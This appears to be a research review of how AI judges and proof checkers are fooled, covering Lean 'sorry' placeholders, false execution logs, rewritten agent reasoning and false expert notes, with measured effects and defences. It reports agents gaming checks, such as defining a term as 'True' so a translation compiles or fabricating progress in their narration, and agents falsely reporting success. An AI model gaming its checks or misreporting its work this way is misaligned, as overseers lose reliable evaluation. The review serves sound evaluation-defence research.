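`theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry`

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that lets people work on one part of a proof and leave another for later. Lean prints a warning but no error. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that the kernel accepts a file containing `sorry` because Lean implements it with an axiom, `sorryAx`, that supplies a proof of any statement. The kernel checks that a proof follows from the axioms it uses, and it treats `sorryAx` like any other axiom.

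A judge that looks only for errors would therefore accept 2 + 2 = 5. *SorryDB* (2026), a collection of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, counts a proof as a solution only if the build succeeds, the number of `sorry` placeholders falls by exactly one, and the goals of the remaining ones stay the same. The verifier agent in *Ax-Prover* (2025) accepts a proof only if the file has no errors and contains neither `sorry` nor the equivalent command `admit`. The system needs this separate agent because the one that writes the proofs sometimes stops while errors remain.

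Searching a file for the word `sorry` can miss a placeholder in another file that the proof relies on. Lean's command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), which uses the command to check proofs in combinatorics, notes that `sorryAx` appears in the list even when the dependence is indirect. Complete proofs usually depend on a few standard axioms too, such as `propext` and `Classical.choice`, so a judge that treats any axiom as a gap would reject good proofs.

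*AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, automates this with a tool that rejects proofs that use `sorry` or any axiom outside a short approved list. To save time, the tool doesn't recheck everything, so a file that used Lean's programming features to add an unchecked result could get through. AXLE's developers consider this rare in ordinary AI-written proofs and name stricter checkers for cases where the risk matters.

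Even a complete proof may prove the wrong statement. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical theorems into Lean and at first counted a translation as successful if it compiled. In the first run, all five files were empty. The developers then required each file to contain at least one substantial declaration, and the system defined "congruent number" as `True`. After further checks, one file had faithful definitions but stated only half of the theorem. Checking the code's form cannot show whether the Lean statement means the same as the original, so someone has to compare the two.

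Language models sometimes make this comparison badly. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library of statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites. A person eventually found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` won't go away.

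### How accurately judges read honest records

No published work appears to measure how often judges misread solver answers or Lean messages. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a similar test for tool results in general. The test changes the result of one tool call in an agent's record and asks the judge to choose between the altered record and the original. But the paper reports no results for this test, only for the part of the benchmark that compares written answers.

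Researchers who use judges in their own experiments sometimes audit them, and these audits give higher figures than the 68% in the study of security tests. In *SYNCHAIN*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on AI agents that use computers. A judge decided from each run's record whether the attack had succeeded. People who assessed a random sample of 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96. The judge found all 32 successful attacks and wrongly reported four failed attacks as successful.

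Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_o is 0.96 and p_e is about 0.55, so κ is 0.911, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's only errors were counting failed attacks as successes, so it put the attack's success rate in this sample at 36% instead of 32%. It found all 32 successful attacks but could still miss some in other samples, since a judge that missed 9% of them would have about a 5% chance of finding all 32.

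Castellani and colleagues audited a judge that decides whether a simulated tool has responded correctly to a call. The judge was right on 680 of 698 responses (97%). It made three errors on the 200 responses that the researchers had checked by hand. A program had graded the other 498, and the judge disagreed with it on 15, though the researchers consider nine of these disagreements too strict rather than wrong.

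The judge's 97% score on the 498 automatically graded responses is weaker evidence than it looks. About 98% of those responses were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 98%. The 200 responses checked by hand are more informative because they included many deliberate errors. But the researchers had refined the judge on handmade examples until it reliably caught each type of error, and the test used similar types, so the judge might do worse on mistakes nobody had anticipated.

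Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between these results and the 68%. The record often shows whether an agent sent a file to an outside server or whether a tool accepted an impossible date. But a judge has to understand what a test was meant to do to tell whether its failure demonstrates a security flaw. A high score on the easier questions is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will handle the harder ones.

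Comparing a judge with people also can't reveal evidence that both lack. If a harness drops the decisive line from a log, a person who reads the same log may make the same mistake as the judge, and the audit will count this as agreement. No one wrote the records in these two audits to deceive the judge, either. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied targeted the agent, so the 96% agreement doesn't measure how often the judge would abandon a correct verdict if someone altered the log.

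## Judges that believe the log over the evidence

Researchers change only the text around the evidence to test whether it sways a judge. If that text is irrelevant to the question, the verdict should stay the same.

Xu ran this test on judges that had to decide whether an AI-generated video showed a requested event. The answer depends only on the frames, so a good judge should give the same verdict with or without the execution log.

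To get realistic failures, Xu wrote prompts for two events in a row, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Some versions replaced the second event with something neutral, such as holding the mug and looking out of the window. In about a third of the clips made from these versions, the video generator added the missing event even when the prompt forbade it. Xu therefore labelled the clips by eye and discarded the unclear ones. Of the 109 that remained, 50 showed the second event and 59 did not.

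The judges saw 16 frames from each clip, either alone or with added text. The text was a narration, a subtitle burned into the frames, or a log, and it either supported or contradicted the event. The supporting log recorded a successful call to the video generator and a check that found all the events present. That check result was false for the 59 failed clips.

| Judge | Failed clips accepted, no text | Failed clips accepted, supporting log | Good clips accepted, no text | Good clips accepted, contradicting log |
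|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |

The three Qwen judges are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the number in each name is its size in billions of parameters. The largest accepted far fewer failed clips than the 8B model when given a false narration (17% against 47%) or a false subtitle (10% against 54%). But when given the log, it accepted them almost as often as the smaller judges did.

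The log barely changed the judgments of the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 109 clips, but Xu could afford to run GPT-5.5 on only 67 and Claude Opus 5 on only 26, ten of them failures. Opus 5 accepted one of those ten. A judge that accepted a third of failed clips would have about a 10% chance of accepting at most one of ten, so the result rules out an effect as large as in the Qwen judges but not a moderate one. Xu also tested DeepSeek-V4, which read another model's description of the frames instead of seeing them. It accepted 6% of failed clips without the log and 9% with it.

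Some kinds of text did sway these models. A supporting subtitle raised GPT-5.4-mini's false accepts from 12% to 27%. In a separate test, judges decided whether the same person appeared in two shots, with or without a false note that the second shot had a new character. Opus 5 accepted all 17 matching pairs without the note but only 76% with it, although Xu describes it as unmoved. Qwen3-VL-32B went from accepting all 17 to accepting none.

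### Why near-misses are the vulnerable cases

The failed clips were near-misses, in which the person almost performs the requested action. Xu uses log-odds to explain why these clips are vulnerable. If a judge accepts a clip with probability P, the log-odds of acceptance are ℓ = ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is one half. The function σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

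Suppose the frames alone give log-odds ℓ and the text adds a fixed amount w. The text then changes the probability of acceptance by

σ(ℓ + w) − σ(ℓ).

The curve σ is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides, so a shift of a given size has the most effect when it starts as far below zero as it ends above it. This happens when ℓ = −w/2. With w = 4, for example:

| What the frames show | ℓ | Accepted without text | Accepted with text |
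|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly not the event | −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Almost the event | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| Clearly the event | 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% |

The same text therefore reverses the verdict on a doubtful clip, where a developer most needs a judge, and has almost no effect on a clear one.

Independent evidence suggests that models combine text and images roughly in this way. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open-weight models a passage and an image that supported different answers. They measured each model's log-odds with only the passage and with only the image, then used a weighted sum of the two to predict its answer when it had both. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded and tested the predictions on cases where both were. The sum explained 80% to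 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth, and it did better than a rule that followed whichever source the model was surer about. But the passages weren't tool logs, and the models were answering questions, not judging an agent's work.

Xu's results on real videos only partly fit the account. Xu showed the judges 100 clips of people doing things such as playing basketball, and asked whether each clip showed a similar but different action. The frames in these clips are clear, and a supporting log raised false accepts much less. The rate rose from 15% to 35% for the 7B judge, from 10% to 17% for the 8B and from 11% to 16% for the 32B. But this log didn't include the false event check, so clearer frames may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

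Even on these clear videos, a contradicting log cut the judges' acceptance of correct clips from between 80% and 89% to between 10% and 21%. If the frames were decisive enough to resist a push towards acceptance, they should also have resisted a similar push towards rejection. The near-miss account therefore explains the false accepts better than the false rejects. Xu reports only acceptance rates, not each clip's log-odds, so nobody has checked the account clip by clip for these judges.

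### What happens when the judge controls repairs

Xu also simulated a repair loop on 36 failed clips. The initial log was less misleading than the one in the first experiment. It contained only the request, the plan and a generation call with the status "success", with no entry for a check of the result.

In each round, the judge saw the frames and the log. If it accepted the clip, the episode ended. If it rejected the clip, a planner chose to generate a new clip, add a narration, or have the judge check the current clip and write the result in the log. The planner had up to four rounds. A new clip was another labelled clip made from the same prompt and had an 85% chance of showing the event.

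One planner was a language model that could choose freely among the three actions. It always chose to generate a new clip, the only action that could fix the problem. With the 8B judge, the loop still ended with a judge pass rate of 1.00 and a true pass rate of 0.28, because the judge had accepted 26 of the 36 failed clips before the planner could act. The planner repaired only the other ten.

The result doesn't depend on the planner. Let N be the number of failed clips and α₀ the share that the judge accepts before any repair. Those α₀N clips leave the loop with the fault still in them. At best, the planner repairs all the others, of which there are (1 − α₀)N. Dividing by N gives

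true pass rate ≤ 1 − α₀.

The 8B judge accepted 72% of the failed clips (α₀ = 0.72), so its ceiling was 0.28. The 32B judge accepted only a quarter of them with this simpler log, so its ceiling was 0.75. Xu's simulations matched the ceiling to two decimal places, but the ceiling follows from counting alone, so the match mainly confirms that the simulation works.

A real loop would usually end slightly below the ceiling, because the judge can also accept a faulty replacement. If 15% of replacements are faulty and the judge accepts 72% of those and every good one, about 11% of the accepted replacements will be faulty. The expected true pass rate would then be about 0.25. In Xu's run, all ten replacements the judge finally accepted happened to be good.

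The ceiling applies to work that starts out faulty. If a share g of first attempts is good and the judge accepts them all, the overall true pass rate is at most

g + (1 − g)(1 − α₀) = 1 − (1 − g)α₀.

With g = 0.85 and α₀ = 0.72, the loop could raise the share of good clips from 85% to at most 89%, while the share by the judge's own figures could reach 100%.

### How a checker's mistakes reach the final judge

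Some systems run a small checker during the work and a stronger judge at the end. To imitate this, Xu had the 8B model check each initial clip, wrote its "PASS" or "FAIL" into the log as a tool result, and gave the log to the 32B judge. The 32B judge's false accept rate rose from 0.25 to 0.69, and the loop's true pass rate fell from 0.75 to 0.31. The 32B judge could see the same frames as before, so the added verdict caused the extra errors.

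Xu models the effect with a formula for a chain of judges, each of which reads the last one's verdict:

αₖ = α + p(1 − α)αₖ₋₁

Here αₖ is the false-accept rate at stage k, and α is the rate at which that stage's judge would accept failed clips on its own. The judge would otherwise reject the remaining share, 1 − α, but the previous stage has passed a share αₖ₋₁ of those clips, and the judge accepts that stage's verdict with probability p.

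The 32B judge's false-accept rate was 0.08 from the frames alone and 0.69 with the 8B checker's line in the log. The checker passed 0.72 of the failed clips. Xu concludes that the judge follows the checker 92% of the time, by solving 0.69 = 0.08 + p × 0.92 × 0.72 for p, the probability that it does so. But the rest of the log had already raised the false-accept rate from 0.08 to 0.25. Starting from 0.25, p is about 0.81, which is a fairer estimate of what the checker's line added.

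The formula also assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If the same difficult clips fool both, the checker's verdict applies to fewer clips that the judge would have rejected, and p must be higher to produce the same 0.69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this overlap directly and argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the system under review did not use.

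Trusting a checker can be reasonable because its verdict depends on the clip, unlike the plan or the status "success". How much trust it deserves depends on its accuracy. If a checker passes nearly every good clip and 72% of the bad ones, a "PASS" should raise the odds that the clip is good by a factor of only about 1/0.72, or 1.4. The 32B judge gave the "PASS" line far more weight than that, but the log didn't include the checker's error rate.

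A judge can make most of its errors without inheriting a mistake from an earlier step. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, describes a pipeline that settles disputes between reviewers and authors in its later steps. The error rate in settling disputes was 31% when the earlier steps had worked correctly and 47% when they hadn't. Cases with earlier mistakes accounted for only about 16% of the errors, because the earlier steps were usually right. In Xu's simulation, every clip was a failure and the checker passed most of them, so there were many more errors to inherit.

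### Rewriting only the agent's narration

A record can mislead a judge without any false tool output. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on web agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel by clicking and typing in a browser. At each step, the record contains a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. A language model rewrote only the reasoning, so any change in the judge's verdict came from the rewriting.

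They used five kinds of rewrite:

| Rewrite | What it does to the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Competence boosting | Makes it sound confident, without new claims |
| Reflective reasoning | Makes it sound slow and careful, without new claims |
| Progress fabrication | Adds steps or results that never happened |
| Environment blaming | Blames invented problems with the website |
| Task reinterpretation | Redefines the task so that the actions seem to fit it |

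In one run, an agent needed a hotel from March 30 but clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, failed the run because of the wrong date. In a rewritten version of the run, the agent claimed to have selected March 30, and the same judge passed it even though the record still showed the click on March 31.

The study covered 800 runs and nine judges. Progress fabrication misled the judges most on average, raising the false accept rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. The rewrites that changed only the style typically added 5 to 10 points, and reflective reasoning had the smallest effect. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were less affected, with the largest reported increases at about 8 points, though o4-mini's rate still more than doubled from 6%.

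The "up to 90%" increase in the abstract is relative. GPT-4o wrongly passed about 29% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% after progress fabrication. It changed its verdict on 42% of the runs it had first marked as failures.

When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, progress fabrication still raised GPT-4o's false accepts by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 with screenshots, so misreading images doesn't fully explain the effect. A judge's accuracy on the original records was also a poor guide to how well it resisted the rewrites, since judges with similar scores reacted very differently.

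An agent can also mislead judges by how it writes its own record, without a separate model rewriting it. A smaller test on 50 tasks compared an agent told to describe its problems plainly with one told to sound confident and play them down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

GPT-5 labelled 500 of the 800 runs. The researchers compared its labels with one human annotator's on 50 tasks and found perfect agreement. The scores they report for other models on the same tasks imply that only two or four of the 50 runs had succeeded, so the agreement is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 recognises failures but weak evidence that it recognises successes. The figures for false accepts need only the failure labels. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the study can't show how much newer ones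 have improved.

Judges often struggle with finished records even when the records haven't been rewritten. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could separate real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly reported success. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything.

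### Telling the judge to ignore the text

The obvious remedy is to warn the judge. Xu told judges to base the verdict only on the frames and not to treat narration, subtitles, logs or plans as evidence. *Gaming the Judge* prompted judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. Brown and colleagues warned their tool-using judges, which had received a false note about an expert's verdict, that any earlier review might be unreliable and told them to reach their own conclusions.

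| Study | Judge | Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Failed clips accepted | 78% | 63% |
| Xu | Qwen3-VL-8B | Failed clips accepted | 90% | 54% |
| Xu | Qwen3-VL-32B | Failed clips accepted | 83% | 41% |
| *Gaming the Judge* | o4-mini | Rise in false accepts | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| *Gaming the Judge* | GPT-4o | Rise in false accepts | 27 points | 18 points |
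| *Gaming the Judge* | Pixtral-12B | Rise in false accepts | 36 points | 32 points |
| Brown and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct verdicts overturned | 18% | 5% |

The warnings helped every judge in the table, but some only slightly. With Xu's warning and a contradicting log, the 8B judge accepted 10% of good clips, up from 8%, and the 32B judge accepted 14%, up from none. Brown and colleagues got the best result, but they call it optimistic because they wrote their warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

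A warning can also make the judge discard useful information. In the same experiment, the note sometimes pushed the judge towards the right answer. It corrected 30% of the verdicts the judge would otherwise have got wrong, but only 12% when the judge had been warned. *Gaming the Judge* found that under its strongest defences, the share of real successes that judges recognised fell by 10 to 20 points. It concluded that the defences made judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

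More computation gave a similar partial benefit in that study. Letting a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 think longer reduced the effect of progress fabrication by roughly two fifths. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts helped GPT-4o and Pixtral-12B, but their false accepts stayed high.

According to Xu, warnings have a weak effect because the instruction has to compete with the text it tells the judge to ignore. Other experiments support this. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, along with a predicted answer from a source whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. The models' answers shifted towards the predictions even when the stated accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among four options, and even when it was 0%, which should have led the models to rule the predicted answer out.

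A builder can instead remove the text, which is the idea behind least-privilege judging. The log is easy to leave out when the judge can answer the question only from the frames. The agent's reasoning is harder to remove, because it can explain why the agent clicked on something. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the reasoning from unaltered records, the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 percentage points.

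### Have judges learned to trust tool logs?

Xu suspects that the Qwen judges learned to treat tool output as authoritative from training on records of agents at work, where a "success" status is usually right. On this view, the newer closed models learned to ignore such logs in this setting. Two results fit this idea. The 32B judge resisted narration and subtitles but not the log, and the closed models resisted the log even though, by Xu's account, they judged the frames alone no better than the 8B judge did.

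The supporting log differed from the narration in format, but it also contained an explicit claim that a check had found all the events. In the repair loop, where the log had no such claim, the 32B judge accepted 25% of the failed clips instead of 83%. The two experiments used different clips, but the gap between 25% and 83% is large. Adding the 8B checker's verdict to the repair loop's log raised the 25% to 69%. For the 32B judge, an explicit verdict seems to matter much more than a log that only records a successful call. The 8B judge, however, accepted 72% of the failed clips on the plan and the "success" status alone.

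In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims in the agent's own reasoning also misled judges, even though no tool output supported them. This suggests a simpler explanation, that judges tend to believe a direct statement that the work is done, whoever made it.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested the role of format more directly. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. When the wrong code was in a tool result, the model gave it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test. When the wrong code was in an earlier assistant message, the model never gave it. But in a third test, Bronder told the model in the prompt to expect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text.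 The tool result had no visible advantage, but the test couldn't have detected one with both rates so close to 100%.

Bronder's task was artificial, and the model had nothing to check the code against, so repeating it was a reasonable answer. The study still shows that Opus 5 will use an unsupported tool result when it has no better evidence, so its resistance in Xu's test probably does not come from a general distrust of tools.

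It may instead have been surer of what it saw. In the log-odds account, a judge rejects a clip at either ℓ = −2 or ℓ = −6, but a shift of 4 raises the probability of acceptance to 88% in the first case and only 12% in the second. Two judges that make equally many mistakes without text and trust the log equally can therefore react very differently to it. Xu's acceptance rates can't show whether a judge was more certain about the frames or trusted the log less.

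The study also can't show that open-weight judges in general trust logs, because all three it tested came from the Qwen family. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) compared the weight that open models give to a document with the weight they give to an image. LLaVA-1.6 favoured the document, with a document-to-image ratio of 1.23, while InternVL3, which is about the same size, favoured the image, with a ratio of 0.68. The documents were image captions with false details, not logs, but the difference suggests that other open models may not behave like Qwen.

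The position of the text may matter too. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) notes that when a prompt always presents text and image in the same order, that order can account for part of a model's apparent reliance on text. Position alone is unlikely to explain why the 32B judge followed the log and not the narration, since Xu put both just before the question. Testing whether the format matters would require placing the same false sentence in the same position, once as a tool result and once as narration, and measuring each judge's log-odds with and without it.

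## Judges that run their own tools and still go wrong

Tools make judges more accurate on many tasks, and a judge that can run its own checks should have less need to rely on a log. But a false claim can still sway a judge that has tools.

### What tools add

*AJ-Bench* compared judges that only read an agent's work with judges that could also search the web and inspect the files, database or application the agent left behind. It scored both kinds with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of accepted work that was good and recall R is the share of good work that the judge accepted. Tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72.

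The benefit depends heavily on the task. Besides the long factual answers described earlier, Findeis and colleagues tested tools on several other kinds of answers:

| Answers to compare | Effect of tools on agreement with the correct labels |
|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | Rose from 38% to 72% with an elaborate prompt |
| Hard school maths problems | Mixed, reaching only about 56%; the elaborate prompt without tools did better |
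| Short factual answers, general maths | Rose |
| Simple programming problems | Fell by up to 9%; the stronger judges had started above 97% |
| Chat and safety questions | Fell by less than 2% |

The large gain on hard programming problems partly reflects how the researchers built the pairs. Each pair set a correct solution from an existing dataset against a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, every judge did worse than chance, possibly because they preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code overcame that preference, so tools might help less when the same writer produced both solutions.

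Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 of the tool-using judge's mistakes. In nine, the judge had chosen the wrong tool, such as a fact-checker when the better answer was a refusal. In 18, it reached the same wrong verdict with and without tools. Training judges to use tools might help, since most receive their tools only after training. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains the judge to run code as it reasons.

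### One false note

Brown and colleagues tested whether tools protect a judge from a misleading claim. They told their tool-using judges to investigate before deciding. Each judge assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, and repeated the three assessments.

The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the note claimed that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed the run, the note claimed that the agent had met them all. Automated checks supplied the correct verdicts. The table shows the flip rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that the judge got wrong once it had the note:

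| Task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases (*AJ-Bench*) | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files (*AJ-Bench*) | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research (*AJ-Bench*) | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All verdicts together | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus 4.7's average over the five datasets. The highest single rate is nearly twice that, though it is based on only 47 verdicts.

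Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are less often swayed by the note when executable tests can settle the question, as in SWE-bench Verified. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 fit this explanation, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS changed more than a third of their correct verdicts on that dataset. Sonnet may have changed few of its correct verdicts there because it had also produced the work it was judging.

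Some verdicts would have changed without the note, since a judge doesn't always decide the same way twice. Taking the majority of three assessments reduces this variation, but the researchers didn't run a second round without the note to measure what remained. Noise can't plausibly explain a rate of 77%, but it could account for part of the lowest rates in the table and part of the 11% average for a weaker note, whose writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the record.

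Without the note, Opus 4.7 is the most accurate of the four judges, with 76% of its verdicts right. If the note appears only where it is false, Opus's accuracy falls to 47%, the lowest of the four, and Sonnet's falls from 75% to 67%. If the note contradicts every verdict, it also corrects some mistakes, and accuracy is 62% for Opus and 75% for Sonnet.

The experiment shows that tools don't remove the influence of a false note. It had no matching judges without tools, so it can't show whether tools reduce that influence.

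### How the judges went wrong

Flips were more common when the two Claude judges, Opus and Sonnet, took more turns to investigate, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. The correlations were negative for the two open-weight judges, at −0.12 for Qwen3 and −0.27 for GPT-OSS.

Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem. The correlations can't establish this, because the judges chose how long to investigate. A difficult case may take more turns and also leave more room for doubt. A judge that finds a conflict between the note and the evidence may keep checking because of it. Settling the question would require randomly assigning different amounts of investigation to the same cases.

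To find out how the judges failed, three people independently classified 97 flips. They compared each judge's work with and without the note, and the majority label decided the category:

| Failure | Share of flips | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: the judge reaches the right conclusion, then defers to the note | 73% | The judge confirms that all 200 rows reached the new database, then writes "I defer to the expert's judgment" and fails the run |
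| Under-investigation: the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right | 18% | The judge finds a 12-row table that the agent made up and never queries the real one, which lists about 300,000 employees |
| Hallucination: the judge invents evidence or a requirement | 9% | The judge objects that two text-editing macros are trivial, although the task asked only for distinct, non-empty ones |

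A panel of language models classified a larger set of flips and also found over-trust to be the Claude judges' main failure, at 67% for Sonnet and 75% for Opus. The panel was less reliable at identifying hallucination, applying that label to 26 of the 97 flips, compared with 9 for the human majority.

Demanding more evidence does little to help over-trusting judges, because they already have the right evidence. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet cite a specific observation for every requirement, its flip rate fell only from 18% to 16%. A second pass that overturned any failing verdict without a cited fault had the same small effect.

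### Why some judges resist a false log

These results seem to conflict with Xu's video test, where a false log did not change the judgments of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Newer evidence shows that logs can sometimes sway closed models. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) asked judges whether a robot in a video was getting closer to its goal or further away. They took clips in which the robot was getting further away and added one log sentence stating that it was advancing. For comparison, they also tried adding a neutral sentence about how the camera recorded the frames, and simply repeating the question.

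The count included only clips that a judge had answered correctly with the frames both in order and in reverse. This excludes a judge that guesses from the clip's length, because reversing the frames doesn't change it.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Changed by false log | Changed by neutral sentence | Changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
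| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol therefore gave up about a third of its correct verdicts because of one false line, without any appeal to an expert.

How sure the judges were of their own evidence may explain much of the difference. Zhao and Yang found 56 clips, probably the clearest ones, that all three judges had answered correctly in both directions. On these clips, the log's effect beyond the neutral sentence fell from 35 to 21 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 10 to 2 for Gemini. This fits the log-odds account from the previous section, in which the same text matters less when the frames are clear. Xu's judges had to spot one visible event, while the judges in the note experiment had to decide whether a long piece of work met every requirement, which leaves more details to doubt. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the run over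 a few "debatable placements".

The source a claim cites and where the claim appears also matter. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible faults and a note claiming that the run had them. Sonnet added 80% of the faults it hadn't already reported when the note cited a domain expert, and 54% when it cited an automated checker. In another test, Sonnet added 77% of the remaining faults when a strongly worded expert's note was in the system prompt, and 43% when the note was a message in the agent's record. Xu's log cited an automated check and came just before the question, so it lacked both the expert source and the system prompt position. But even the weaker versions of the note had large effects on Sonnet, so these differences can't fully explain why Opus 5 ignored the log.

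The experiments also used different models. GPT-6.1 Sol ran with little reasoning and low image detail, which may have made it less certain. Xu tested Opus 5 on only ten failed clips. Nobody has yet given one judge the same cases with both kinds of text in both positions, which would distinguish between these explanations.

### Agents that trust their tools too much or too little

The judges in the note experiment abandoned good evidence from their tools. A judge can also go wrong by believing a false tool result. The best evidence on this comes from question-answering agents, not judges.

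Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a code executor, then changed the numbers the executor returned. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed its sign half the time. The models gave the false number as their answer in 35.5% of cases on average. With factors from about 2 to 101, they still did so in 24.5% of cases.

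Relying on a calculator is usually sensible, so the researchers also looked at problems that each model could solve without one. Under the milder change, the four GPT models, all small or open-weight, gave the false number on 49.1% to 60.2% of these problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7.1%, and Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, on 4.7%.

Some agents noticed the problem but still gave the false number, much like the over-trusting judges. When two Qwen models adopted a false number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%.

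Across six models, agents adopted 40.2% of false outputs from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. In the second case the agents had no tool to call, so the change in source may not be the only cause. With web search results, the source made almost no difference.

Models also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct tool results. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open-weight models that write and run code while solving maths problems. (This Xu is not the author of the video study.) One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had worked out 18 itself and gave that instead. The study tested four models on four sets of problems, and in every pairing at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring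 a correct result in this way.

The 15% is a share of wrong answers and the 35.5% is a share of cases with a false result, so the two aren't comparable. Together they show that a judge can't safely make a rule of trusting either the tool or itself.

### What calibrated trust would require

Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. Let o be the odds, on the judge's own evidence, that a run succeeded. Suppose that a reviewer rejects a share a of failed runs and a share b of successful ones, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. After a rejection, the odds should become

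o × b/a.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a rejection divides the odds by nine:

| Judge's own evidence | Odds before | Odds after | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general impression, right 75% of the time | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Fail the run |
| A direct count of all 200 rows | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 | Pass the run |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that the judges in the note experiment were at fault when they deferred even after a direct check had settled the question. Without the note, their verdicts were right only 71% to 76% of the time, so in other cases deferring to a real expert would often have been reasonable.

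To apply the formula, a judge needs to know how reliable each source is and weigh that information correctly. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to false search results and told six models to take the scores into account. The models adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. A calibrated agent would have shown a much larger gap between the two rates.

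A general warning doesn't calibrate judges' trust in the log either. When Zhao and Yang told judges that the log might be wrong, the false log changed only one of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, compared with 32 without the warning. But the warning also stopped Gemini from benefiting when the log was right.

The judge also has to know how strong its own evidence is. Xu and colleagues estimate this from the probabilities that a model assigns as it writes code. If pᵢ is the highest probability the model gives to any candidate for the i-th token (a word or part of a word), its confidence in n tokens of code is

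C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

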